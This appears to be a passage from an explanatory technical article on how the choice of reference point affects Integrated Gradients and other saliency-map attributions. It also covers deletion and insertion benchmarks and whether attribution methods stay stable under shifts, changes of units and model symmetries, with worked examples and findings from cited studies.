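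The reference point determines both the factor $x_i - x'_i$ and the images at which IG measures the slopes. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the network's output rose quickly at the start of the line from the reference to the photograph, then hardly changed. Most of what IG adds up therefore comes from the start of the line, where the input is a faint version of the photograph on top of the reference image. Changing the reference changes these influential early images.

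### Reference points for text

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. IG scores each of these numbers, and the analyst adds up the scores within each embedding to get one score per token. The analyst therefore needs a separate embedding to represent a missing word.

Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros. No real token has this embedding, so it is not a valid input. They defended it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limit of unimportance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three other options for the language model RoBERTa:

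- the padding token, which fills unused positions at the end of a short text
- the mask token, which hides a word that the model has to guess
- the mean of all the model's input embeddings

Of the reference points, the mask token has the clearest meaning, provided that the model was trained with it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position. For such a model, the mask means that nothing is known about the word. According to the paper, autoregressive models, which write text one token after another, have no equivalent. They never learned to treat a zero embedding or a padding token as an absence of information.

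With no natural reference point to choose, researchers use whatever the model or the software offers. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces prompt tokens with the end-of-text token. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that read both text and images, uses a black image for the picture and the padding token for the user's text, or the end-of-text token if the model has no padding token. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default IG reference in Captum, a widely used attribution library. For a related method, the same study replaces every token with token number 0, and what that token is depends on the model's vocabulary.

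The blind spot can be useful in text. In the RoBERTa study, the reference keeps the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the text. Because these tokens equal their reference values, they get exactly zero, and the map divides the whole difference in output among the words. If an analyst replaced the special tokens too, some of the difference could be attributed to them.

Researchers face the same choice when they switch off a component of a language model to see what it does. They can replace its activations (the numbers it passes on) with zeros, with their average over many texts, or with its activations on a different text. The rest of the model may never have received zeros from that component, so using them can cause damage that exaggerates the component's importance. An average removes what is specific to the current text but keeps what is common to all texts, and activations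 from another text bring in that text's information.

### Reference points for signals

A physical measurement seldom has an obvious "off" value to use as a reference point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists several candidates for weather and climate models: the long-term average for the day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run from the same set of forecasts. The average for the day of the year suits asking why today is unusual for the season, while a reference forecast suits asking why two forecasts differ. The average over all days is simple to compute, but with many variables it may be a state of the atmosphere that never occurs, and the model's slopes there may mean little.

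The study applied IG to the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables whose values circle around two lobes. The reference was the system's average state. Near the centre, all three variables appeared to have little importance because the inputs there are almost equal to the reference, as in the killer whale example.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) describes two reference points for recordings of brain activity. The first is all zeros, described as a complete absence of signal. The second is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistics of a recording but destroys its patterns over time. But Šarčević and Frid standardise each channel, so the reference of zeros is a flat line at the channel's average in the training data.

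### How large the effect is in practice

Sturmfels and colleagues tested their reference images on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step, replacing them with either an average value or a blurred version, and measured how fast the network's score for the correct class fell. A faster fall suggests that the map gave high scores to pixels the network relied on. References drawn from uniform noise or the training data did better than most others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. When the test removed a box around the centre of each map's scores, all the references performed alike, and only slightly better than random maps. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference.

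More recent studies often use a measure called DiffID, the difference between insertion and deletion, which Yang and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their scores in the map.
2. Deletion: start with the full image, remove the highest-scoring pixels first, and record the model's output for the class at each step.
3. Insertion: start with all the pixels removed, restore the highest-scoring ones first, and record the output again.
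4. Average the output over the steps of each test, and subtract the deletion result from the insertion result.

With a good map, the model's output falls quickly in the deletion test and rises quickly in the insertion test, so a higher DiffID (the insertion score minus the deletion score) is better. A random map should have a DiffID of about zero. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with the image network VGG-16, random maps scored 0.227 in both tests. Yang and colleagues fill removed pixels with an average value because black patches would create artificial edges. Both tests feed the model damaged images unlike those in its training data, and subtracting one score from the other cancels some, but not all, of the resulting disturbance.

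*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used DiffID to measure the effect of the reference point, testing the network ResNet18 on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. It compared IG with two variants that replace the straight line with another path. Guided IG first changes the pixels with the smallest slopes, and Spectral IG brings in the coarse structure of the image before the fine detail.

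| Method | Zero (black) | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing only the reference point nearly doubled IG's score. It also changed the ranking of the methods, with Guided IG first when the reference was the average colour and last when it was the blurred copy. Spectral IG led IG by 0.189 with a black reference but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, so a researcher who tested only black references would not see how much the new path's advantage depends on the reference.

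Identical maps would get identical scores, so these results prove that the reference changed IG's maps. They do not measure how different the maps look, because two maps can highlight different pixels and still score the same. The highest score also does not show which reference is right, since the test itself has to replace the removed pixels with something.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports smaller effects on several measures. It compares twelve reference images and finds no consistent pattern across networks. On one network, the deletion score was 0.537 with either zeros or the average colour and 0.564 with a blurred copy. But on another network, a measure of how strongly the map reacts to small changes in the input rose from 1.07 with zeros to 2.74 with the average colour. The paper proposes its own variant of IG, so the small differences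 may be due to that variant and may not hold for plain IG.

Šarčević and Frid also found fairly stable results with a network that distinguished 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people using recordings from 19 electrodes. When they changed the reference point, the ranking of the electrodes and the set of the most important ones stayed similar. The paper is not entirely clear about which references they compared, because the methods section lists zeros and Gaussian noise, while the results section lists zeros and a reference specific to each person.

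Their rankings also combine many maps. They dropped the signs of the scores, averaged them over each two-second segment, and then over each person's segments and five trained networks. This averaging can cancel out differences between individual maps. The result therefore supports using IG to find which electrodes the networks rely on in general, but it gives a doctor much less reason to trust one patient's map.

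## When two maps of the same prediction differ, is one of them wrong?

A doctor who receives two different maps of the same patient's prediction needs to know whether one is wrong. Kindermans and colleagues hold that at least one is wrong if the maps differ only because of something the model ignores. Other researchers hold that both can be correct, because changing the reference point changes the question. If one map is wrong, a better method is needed, but if both are correct, a caption stating the reference point is enough.

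### The map as a description of the model

People use saliency maps to learn what a model does with its input. Suppose a model's output rises by 0.1 for each degree of temperature. Switching the input from Celsius to kelvins adds a constant 273.15, and correcting the bias keeps the predictions the same. For a day at 20 °C, gradient times input gives the temperature a score of 2 in Celsius and about 29.3 in kelvins, although the weather, the prediction and the model's response to each extra degree are the same. If the score is supposed to describe the model, this difference is an error, because it comes entirely from the choice of scale.

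Kindermans and colleagues also argue that an analyst who cannot work out what a choice of reference point implies cannot say how reliable the map is. They found that switching between two reference points visibly changed the maps that both Integrated Gradients (IG) and Deep Taylor Decomposition produced for photographs classified by the network VGG16. They doubt that careful data preparation is enough. Normalising the data before computing a map can cancel a particular shift, but it protects only against the transformations it was designed to cancel.

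### The map as an answer to a question

The opposing view draws on research into how people explain things. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of work from the social sciences, describes why-questions as contrasts between a fact and a "foil", an alternative that did not happen. Someone who asks why a train was late may be asking why it wasn't on time or why it wasn't cancelled, and these questions have different true answers. In a saliency map, the reference point serves as the foil.

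Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argue in *Carefully choose the baseline* that attribution requires a reference point even for a linear model. If the model has weights $w_i$, crediting feature $i$ with $w_i x_i$ implicitly assumes a reference point of zero. The general solution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the feature's value at the reference point. The need for a reference therefore comes from the task of attribution, not from the complexity of neural networks.

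They demonstrated the effect with a small network that reads a map of one year's surface temperatures, divided into 10,512 cells, and predicts the global average temperature without the year's natural fluctuations. They trained it on 70 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100 and tested it on 10 others, where its average error was about 0.068 °C. For the year 2022 in one simulation, the network predicted 15.4 °C. They then explained this single prediction with four reference points:

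| Reference point | Prediction there | Sum of the scores | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

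With zero as the reference, the map shows why the planet is not at freezing point, and the heat of the tropics dominates. With 1850–1880 as the reference, it shows which regions made 2022 warmer than that period. The Himalayas matter little in the first map but a great deal in the second. IG and Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, so the differences between rows come from the choice of reference, not the method.

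*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reaches the same conclusion with the Lorenz system. When the reference for IG was the average state, the two lobes looked roughly alike. When it was a state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance was close to zero nearby and grew towards the right lobe. "Neither picture is wrong", the paper says, since the network and the method were the same in both. It also warns that a variable may look important merely because its value is far from the reference. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and a meaning for the absence of a feature.

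Mamalakis and colleagues limit their claim to models that predict a quantity. They argue that in classification the classes already supply the alternatives, so a single reference without information should suffice, ideally one for which the model assigns equal probability to all classes. This matters for the dispute because Kindermans and colleagues worked with classifiers. However, people can also ask several sensible questions about a classifier's prediction, such as why the model chose one particular class over another. *GANMEX* (2020) uses an image-generating network to build reference points for answering that kind of question.

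### What the constant shift does to the question

The constant shift from the digit experiments is a good test of the two views. Let $f_2(z) = f_1(z - m)$ be the network that compensates for a shift of $m$, and suppose the analyst moves the reference point together with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$. IG then gives

$$A_i(f_2,\, x+m,\, x'+m) = \big[(x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i)\big] \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_2\big(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha$$

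In the bracket, $m_i$ cancels. Inside the integral, the slope of $f_2$ at any point equals the slope of $f_1$ at that point minus $m$. The right-hand side is therefore

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_1\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = A_i(f_1,\, x,\, x')$$

So the map does not change. The same holds for Shapley values with a single reference point, because every mixture of actual and reference values also shifts by $m$, and $f_2$ cancels the shift.

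The map changes only if the analyst leaves the reference at zero while the data move, which amounts to using $-m$ as the reference on the original data:

$$A_i(f_2,\, x+m,\, 0) = A_i(f_1,\, x,\, -m)$$

For the digits, $m$ was −1 at every pixel, so $-m$ is an image filled with ones. A zero reference is therefore a black image when pixels run from 0 to 1 and a white image when they run from −1 to 0. The first map explains the difference between the digit's score and a black image's score, and the second uses a white image instead.

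Both maps can be correct, as in the earlier model with weights (2, 1). Shifting both features by −1 changed its map for the input (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (0, −1), although the output stayed at 2. After the shift, the zero reference is the point (1, 1) in the original encoding, where the output is 3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), only the second feature changes and the output falls by 1, which is what the map (0, −1) shows.

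The derivation also explains why the checkerboard and the cat appear in the maps. After a patterned shift, a zero reference corresponds to the negative of the pattern in the original encoding, so IG compares the digit with an image that contains the pattern. IG's calculation is correct, but no reader of the map would have asked for that comparison.

### Can a map ever be wrong?

If a change of reference excuses every difference, the question view excuses too much. In a linear model whose weights are all different from zero, an analyst can justify any list of scores $A_i$ by choosing

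$$x'_i = x_i - \frac{A_i}{w_i}$$

For example, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) gave the map (0, 2) for the shifted model above. IG gives the same scores in the original encoding when the reference point is (1, −2), where the output is zero. Being a correct answer to some question is therefore a very low standard for a map.

Sarpong and Commey call dependence on the reference point a failure if the researcher does not state which reference point they used, or presents the map as the only correct one when it depends on a setting. Otherwise, they regard the dependence as correct behaviour.

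Even when the reference is stated, it can be the wrong one for the reader. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) gives the example of a model that distinguishes healthy people from Alzheimer's patients by the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region. Ideally, a positive score would point towards health and a negative one towards disease. Suppose a larger volume always raises the model's output for "healthy". With a reference volume of zero, the hippocampus gets a positive score in every patient, however much it has shrunk. If the reference is instead the average volume in healthy people, a shrunken hippocampus gets a negative score. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor looking for signs of disease needs the second.

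Some maps are wrong whichever reference point is used. If the model never uses a feature, the slope of its output with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so IG gives the feature a score of zero for every reference point. A map that gives such a feature a nonzero score misdescribes the model.

### Reference points that nobody chose

The argument that neither map is wrong because each answers a different question works best for IG and SHAP, where the analyst has to supply a reference and can report it. Gradient times input and LRP, in their standard forms, do not let the analyst choose one. Mamalakis and colleagues observe that users are often unaware of a reference the method fixes for them, and that geoscientists typically do not discuss the reference at all.

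The meaning of the hidden zero depends on how the data were prepared. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that in standardised data, zero is the average state, which is often a sensible comparison. In the raw coordinates of the Lorenz system, zero is a state the system never visits.

The comparison behind a map is harder to state for LRP. Under Deep Taylor Decomposition, every neuron has its own root point, so there may be no single reference input for the whole map. One common rule passes on only positive contributions. Its reference leaves all the opposing inputs at their actual values, so they never receive any relevance. An analyst who picks this rule has chosen a comparison, but would find it hard to describe in a caption.

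The person looking at the map has even less information. They cannot tell from two heatmaps of the same digit, with the same predicted class, that one used black as the reference and the other white. The sum of the scores is sometimes a clue, but in the product example with three reference points, all the maps had the same sum.

The algebra therefore supports the question view for IG and Shapley values, provided that the map is shown with its reference. Without the reference, Kindermans and colleagues' complaint still holds, because viewers will naturally read the map as a description of the model alone. The complaint is strongest against methods in which the reference is set without the analyst being told.

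### Deletion and insertion tests

A benchmark might seem to offer a way out of the dispute: use whichever map best identifies the features that matter to the model. The most popular benchmarks are the deletion and insertion tests that DiffID combines, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. Let $u$ be the order of the features from the highest score to the lowest, and let $\Pi(x, u_{1:i})$ be the input after the tester has replaced the first $i$ of them. The deletion score is

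$$\mathrm{Deletion}(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big)$$

A low deletion score and a high insertion score are both good. Neither test requires a known correct map. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that optimise the two scores directly.

Both tests need a value to put in place of a removed feature, and this brings the reference point back. Recall the investor with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, whose predicted capital is $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, or 115,000 dollars. The deletion test produces these outputs after the first and second replacements:

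| Order of removal | Replacing with zero | Replacing with the typical investor's amounts |
|---|---|---|
| First investment, then second | 10,000, then 0 | 109,750, then 101,750 |
| Second investment, then first | 105,000, then 0 | 107,000, then 101,750 |

The best map ranks the first investment higher when the replacement values are zeros, and the second higher when they are the typical investor's 95,000 and 200 dollars. In any linear model, replacing $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly the IG score with $r$ as the reference. The map whose reference equals the replacement value therefore scores best on the test. An analyst cannot use the test to decide which reference to use, because the tester has already chosen one by choosing the replacement value.

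The same circularity arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of setting features to zero, should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion tests that track the prediction's probability. The paper instead tracks how often the predicted class changes, which may weaken that advantage.

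Sometimes a benchmark barely separates the candidate reference points. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared IG reference points for RoBERTa by removing the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those words, and reports that all the references performed very similarly. Zero was preferred largely because the model's output at that reference was the lowest, or nearly so, for texts of every length.

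### How far the winner depends on the replacement value

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested this dependence on image classifiers. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using the network ResNet50 and over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. They varied only what replaced the removed pixels:

- added random noise
- a single value, such as zero, the mean or the median
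- local replacements, such as the average of the surrounding area or shuffled pixels
- versions of the image that keep only part of its frequency content

The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on the replacement. A larger comparison of deletion and insertion covered 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. A second type of network, a Vision Transformer, showed the same instability. Picard and colleagues warn that a researcher could choose the replacement to make a particular method win.

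They also prove that the problem does not depend on deep networks. For a linear model where deleted features are replaced with zero, four methods get the best possible deletion score: gradient times input, IG with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output, while RISE averages the output over many random masks. All four rank the features by $w_i x_i$. The proof uses the rearrangement inequality, which here means that the largest drops should come first, because an early drop lowers the output at every later step.

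In their second case, they add random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. They conclude that the best order now depends only on the weights, from largest to smallest, so the raw gradient and SmoothGrad perform best. This conclusion contains a sign error. The noise averages one half, so altering feature $i$ raises the expected output by $w_i/2$. The output therefore stays lowest when the features with the smallest weights are altered first, which makes the raw gradient's order the worst.

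The correction doesn't change the broader conclusion that the best removal order depends on the replacement, even in a model with two weights. Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 3 and the best order is the one that gives lower outputs. With zeros, removing $x_1$ first is better, giving outputs of 1 and then 0, compared with 2 and then 0 when $x_2$ goes first. With the noise, removing $x_2$ first is better, giving average outputs of 3.5 and then 4.5, compared with 4 and then 4.5 when $x_1$ goes first.

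Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, unlike anything in the training data. They measured how unusual each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. Insertion may therefore give high scores to maps that quickly make the image look normal again, whether or not they identify the reasons for the original prediction.

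Subtracting one score from the other does not stop the rankings of attribution methods from depending on the replacement. Earlier researchers proposed the Symmetric Relevance Gain, which uses the same subtraction as DiffID, to reduce this dependence. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements and found that the rankings still changed. They suspect that the earlier study found more stable rankings because its replacements removed too little information.

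### A replacement made for each model

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing images unlike those the network was trained on. None of the existing replacements they tested did both well. The ones that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. The network confidently predicted some class even for images that look empty to people.

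Filling the deleted region with realistic content does not necessarily make the deletion test more reliable. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, and a saliency map correctly ranks the snow highest. The test removes the snow first, but an image generator fills the region with more snow, so the network still has the evidence it relied on. Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image being tested.

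One proposal is to build a separate reference image for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that only that layer's biases produce the class scores. To keep the image fairly natural, the optimiser fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjusts only the positions of the patterns. The resulting images removed information more effectively and stayed closer to the training data than the alternatives. They also looked very different from one network to another.

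Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their program may not find the best image. Part of the improvement also follows from the design, because they use the size of the class scores to measure how much information was removed, and the program makes the inputs to those scores as small as it can. A better balance between the two goals does not prove that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

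The proposal also depends on a choice of zero inside the network, because its replacement image must make the numbers entering the last layer zero. An engineer could add a constant to these numbers and adjust the layer's biases to compensate, as in the constant shift of the input. All predictions would stay the same, but a different image, or none at all, would now produce zeros. Two networks with identical predictions could therefore have different replacement images, and the deletion test could rank the same methods differently.

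Another approach is to train a new model on altered images, so that it is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. In the ROAR test, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, researchers remove the highest-scoring features throughout the dataset, train a new model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removal. But the new model is not the one that the maps explained, and the researchers still have to choose what to put in place of the removed features.

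### Tests with a known answer

The Lorenz system allows a stricter test because its equations are known. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* computed the true slopes from these equations and built three physical standards: the slopes themselves, the slopes multiplied by the state, and the slopes averaged along a path from a reference. It compared these standards with maps of a network trained to forecast the system. Each family of methods agreed best with the standard constructed in the same way. Excluding the LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions, the sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching standard and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Knowing the equations did not identify a single correct map, but it did show how well each method estimated its corresponding physical quantity.

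Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text models. They add words that give away the correct label to the training texts, check that the trained model relies on these words, and see whether a saliency method ranks them near the top. If the reference text does not contain an added word, a map that gives that word little credit has missed something the model has been shown to use.

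## Which methods hold steady under which transformations?

A constant shift moves the zero point of each feature. Analysts also change units, take logarithms, and reorder or rotate their data, and a classifier's raw class scores can contain a term that doesn't affect its predictions. These changes can all leave predictions the same, but each alters a different set of saliency maps, so a method that is stable under a constant shift may not be stable under another change.

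### Changing the units

Suppose an analyst multiplies feature $i$ by a positive number $s$ and divides the model's first-layer weights for that feature by $s$. Every prediction stays the same. With tildes marking the new encoding, the slope becomes

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial \tilde x_i} = \frac{1}{s}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the new value, $s x_i$, so $s$ cancels and the score stays the same.

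For example, a model might predict that a delivery takes 0.004 minutes per metre plus 3 minutes per stop. A trip of 5,000 metres with two stops then takes 26 minutes. If the analyst switches to kilometres, the weight becomes 4 and the distance becomes 5. The maps, with the score for distance first, are as follows:

| Method | Distance in metres | Distance in kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | (0.004, 3) | (4, 3) |
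| Gradient times input | (20, 6) | (20, 6) |
| IG, compared with a trip of 2 km and one stop | (12, 3) | (12, 3) |

The raw gradient ranks the number of stops far above distance when distance is in metres, but below it when distance is in kilometres. Both pairs of slopes are correct, but the first compares the effect of one more stop with that of one more metre, and the second compares it with that of one more kilometre. Raw gradients therefore fail this change-of-units test, although they pass the constant-shift test, while gradient times input passes the change-of-units test and fails the constant-shift test.

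IG passes both tests if the analyst transforms the reference point in the same way as the data. An analyst who converts the distances from metres to kilometres but leaves the reference at 2,000 would compare a trip of 5 km with one of 2,000 km, and the distance would get a score of −7,980 minutes. A reference of zero needs no conversion, because zero metres is also zero kilometres.

For images, a change of scale is usually harmless. Rescaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies every gradient by 255, but the heatmap looks the same once the software has adjusted its colours. Saliency scores for tables are more vulnerable because analysts often standardise the data, subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The division changes how columns rank by raw gradient, and the subtraction changes their gradient-times-input scores.

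### Affine scale invariance

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, combine the two tests in one axiom, affine scale invariance. It requires that neither the zero point nor the unit of a feature affect its attribution. Their example is a model that uses temperature, which should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Let $\tilde x_j = c\,x_j + d$ be the new value of one feature, let $\tilde x'_j = c\,x'_j + d$ be its new reference value, and let $\tilde f$ be the model adjusted to the new encoding. The axiom is then

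$$A_i(\tilde f, \tilde x, \tilde x') = A_i(f, x, x') \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

The formula printed in their paper swaps the two functions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) states it correctly and proves it briefly for methods that add up slopes along a path. In the new encoding, the path covers $c$ times the distance in the rescaled feature, while the slope is $c$ times smaller, so the product is the same at every step. The proof covers IG, and also Shapley values with a single reference point, since these average over paths that change one feature at a time.

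Sundararajan and Najmi prove that IG is the only method that satisfies one list of properties, and that single-reference Shapley values are the only method that satisfies another. Both lists include the axiom of affine scale invariance. They differ in one property, which for IG is proportionality. This requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero.

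This difference matters when the new encoding is not a straight-line function of the old one. Suppose a model predicts a shop's revenue by multiplying the number of visitors by the average purchase. The reference is one visitor and 1 dollar, and the input is 100 visitors and 10 dollars, so the maps must divide 999 dollars. If the analyst replaces both features with their base-10 logarithms and the model compensates, the reference becomes (0, 0) and the input (2, 1). The output now depends only on the sum of the features, so IG must divide the total in the ratio of two to one:

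| Method | Original values | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| IG | (544.5, 454.5) | (666, 333) |
| Shapley values | (544.5, 454.5) | (544.5, 454.5) |

IG changes with the encoding because a straight line between two points in one encoding is a curve in the other, so IG measures the slopes at different places. Shapley values with a single reference stay the same, because they use the model's output only at mixtures of actual and reference values, and those mixtures describe the same shops in either encoding. The same holds for any reversible change made to one feature at a time. The raw gradient, like IG, changes. The slope with respect to a natural logarithm is the old slope times the old value, so the raw gradient in the new encoding equals gradient times input in the old one.

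A method can satisfy affine scale invariance and still give misleading scores. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the original form of SHAP, which uses the model's expected output given the known features, always satisfies this axiom, because the patients at 37 °C are still the same patients when their temperature is recorded as 98.6 °F. They tested it on data from 442 diabetes patients with a linear model that used only three of ten features, estimating the expectation from training patients with matching values. SHAP gave nonzero scores to the seven unused features, while Shapley values with a single reference gave them zero.

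Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the result worse, giving all ten features identical scores. With noise, no two patients share an exact value, so the value of any one feature identifies a single patient. The first feature in each ordering therefore gets the whole difference from the average, and averaging over all orderings divides that difference equally among the features.

### Symmetries of the model

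In the examples so far, someone adjusts the model to a new encoding. Other models, like the heartbeat detector, give the same output after some transformations without any adjustment. An image classifier may recognise a shirt wherever it is in the picture, and the output of a model of molecules should not depend on the order in which a chemist numbers the atoms. Mathematicians call such transformations symmetries of the model.

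Crabbé and van der Schaar distinguish two ways in which an explanation $e$ can respect a symmetry $g$:

- *Invariance* means that the explanation stays the same: $e(gx) = e(x)$. This suits a list of the training examples that most influenced a prediction.
- *Equivariance* means that the explanation moves with the input: $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$. This suits a saliency map, whose bright area should follow the shirt.

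They measure each property with a score that averages over the set $G$ of all the model's symmetries:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{sim}\big(e(gx),\, e(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{sim}\big(e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big)$$

For saliency maps, "sim" is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. A perfect equivariance score therefore means that the map's pattern moved correctly, even if all the scores grew or shrank by the same factor.

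Integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input are provably equivariant if the symmetry only reorders the features, as moving an image does with its pixels, and leaves the reference point unchanged. An all-black image meets the second condition because it looks the same after any move, but a checkerboard or the average of many centred photographs generally does not.

For the product $x_1 x_2$, whether IG respects the symmetry between the two features depends on the reference. Swapping the features changes neither the function's output nor the input (1, 1), so an equivariant map must give both features the same score at that input. IG does so with the reference (0, 0), but with (1, 0) it attributes the whole output to the second feature.

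Raw gradients need no reference, and they also rotate with the coordinates. For example, the squared distance from the origin is $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. A rotation that moves the point (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) also rotates the gradient from (2, 0) to (1.6, 1.2). IG with a zero reference gives (1, 0) before the rotation and (0.64, 0.36) after it, whereas rotating the first map would give (0.8, 0.6).

No complete map could follow every rotation in this example. The scores must sum to 1, but following a half-turn would reverse the sign of every score and make the sum −1. Rotating a photograph by a quarter-turn does not cause this conflict because it only reorders the pixels, which leaves the sum of their scores unchanged.

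### The test on seven datasets

Crabbé and van der Schaar measured these scores on models built to ignore particular transformations:

| Data | What the model should ignore |
|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Sliding the recording in time |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | Renumbering the atoms |
| 3D objects, each a cloud of 1,000 points | Reordering the points |
| Film reviews | Reordering the words |
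| Images of clothing (FashionMNIST) | Moving the image sideways or vertically |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100 and STL-10) | Rotating and reflecting the image |

The evaluation used between 433 and 1,000 test examples per dataset. A thousand points have too many orderings to try them all, so for the molecules and the 3D objects, the evaluation sampled 50 random reorderings per example.

Gradient SHAP and Feature Permutation consistently failed to hold steady, even when the model was exactly invariant. Gradient SHAP averages slopes at points between the input and randomly drawn references. Feature Permutation replaces a feature with a value drawn at random from other inputs. In one example, moving a T-shirt in the image left its predicted probability unchanged, but the Gradient SHAP map changed. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute both failures to the random references, which generally change under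 a symmetry. An analyst could reduce the problem by adding the moved copies of every reference to the background data, so that the set as a whole stays the same.

### Averaging over symmetries

As a general remedy, they propose computing the explanation for every transformed version of the input and averaging the results:

$$e_{\mathrm{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} e(gx)$$

Averaging the explanations for all transformed versions of an input gives a new explanation that is invariant, because every version has the same average. In tests on methods that detect whether a concept, such as a type of abnormal heartbeat, is present in the model's internal representation, invariance rose steadily with the number of transformations in the average and became perfect when all of them were used.

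A saliency map needs equivariance, however, and this average does not provide it. If a correct map follows an abnormal heartbeat through every position in a recording, the average of all those maps is flat. To repair a saliency map, the analyst has to undo each transformation before averaging:

$$e_{\mathrm{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} e(gx)$$

For the product $x_1 x_2$ with the reference (1, 0), the plain average is still (0, 1), because swapping the features does not change the input. Undoing the swap before averaging gives the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is (0.5, 0.5), as the symmetry requires.

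Both averages multiply the computation by the number of transformations, although averaging over a random sample of transformations gives an approximation with less computation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prefer methods that respect the symmetry by design, where such methods exist.

### Models that are only nearly invariant

The guarantees for saliency maps can fail when a model is only approximately invariant to a transformation. On the photographs, Crabbé and van der Schaar used networks whose design strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections but does not enforce it. During training, the predictions stayed almost invariant, but the equivariance of the gradients collapsed. They found a similar problem in networks that learned to be almost invariant to shifts by training on randomly shifted images, where the saliency maps lost much of their equivariance.

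Two functions can have almost equal values but very different slopes. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ to a model's output never changes it by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by as much as 1. So a developer who checks only that the predictions stay nearly the same learns little about the maps.

### A reference that follows the heartbeat

A reference point that a transformation leaves unchanged may not be a sensible comparison. For example, shifting an electrocardiogram in time doesn't change a flat line at zero, but no living heart produces a flat line. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, instead let the reference shift. They recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and trained a network that identified the activity with 98.5% accuracy. For IG, they used the person's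 sitting recording as the reference, because cardiologists also compare a recording with one made at rest.

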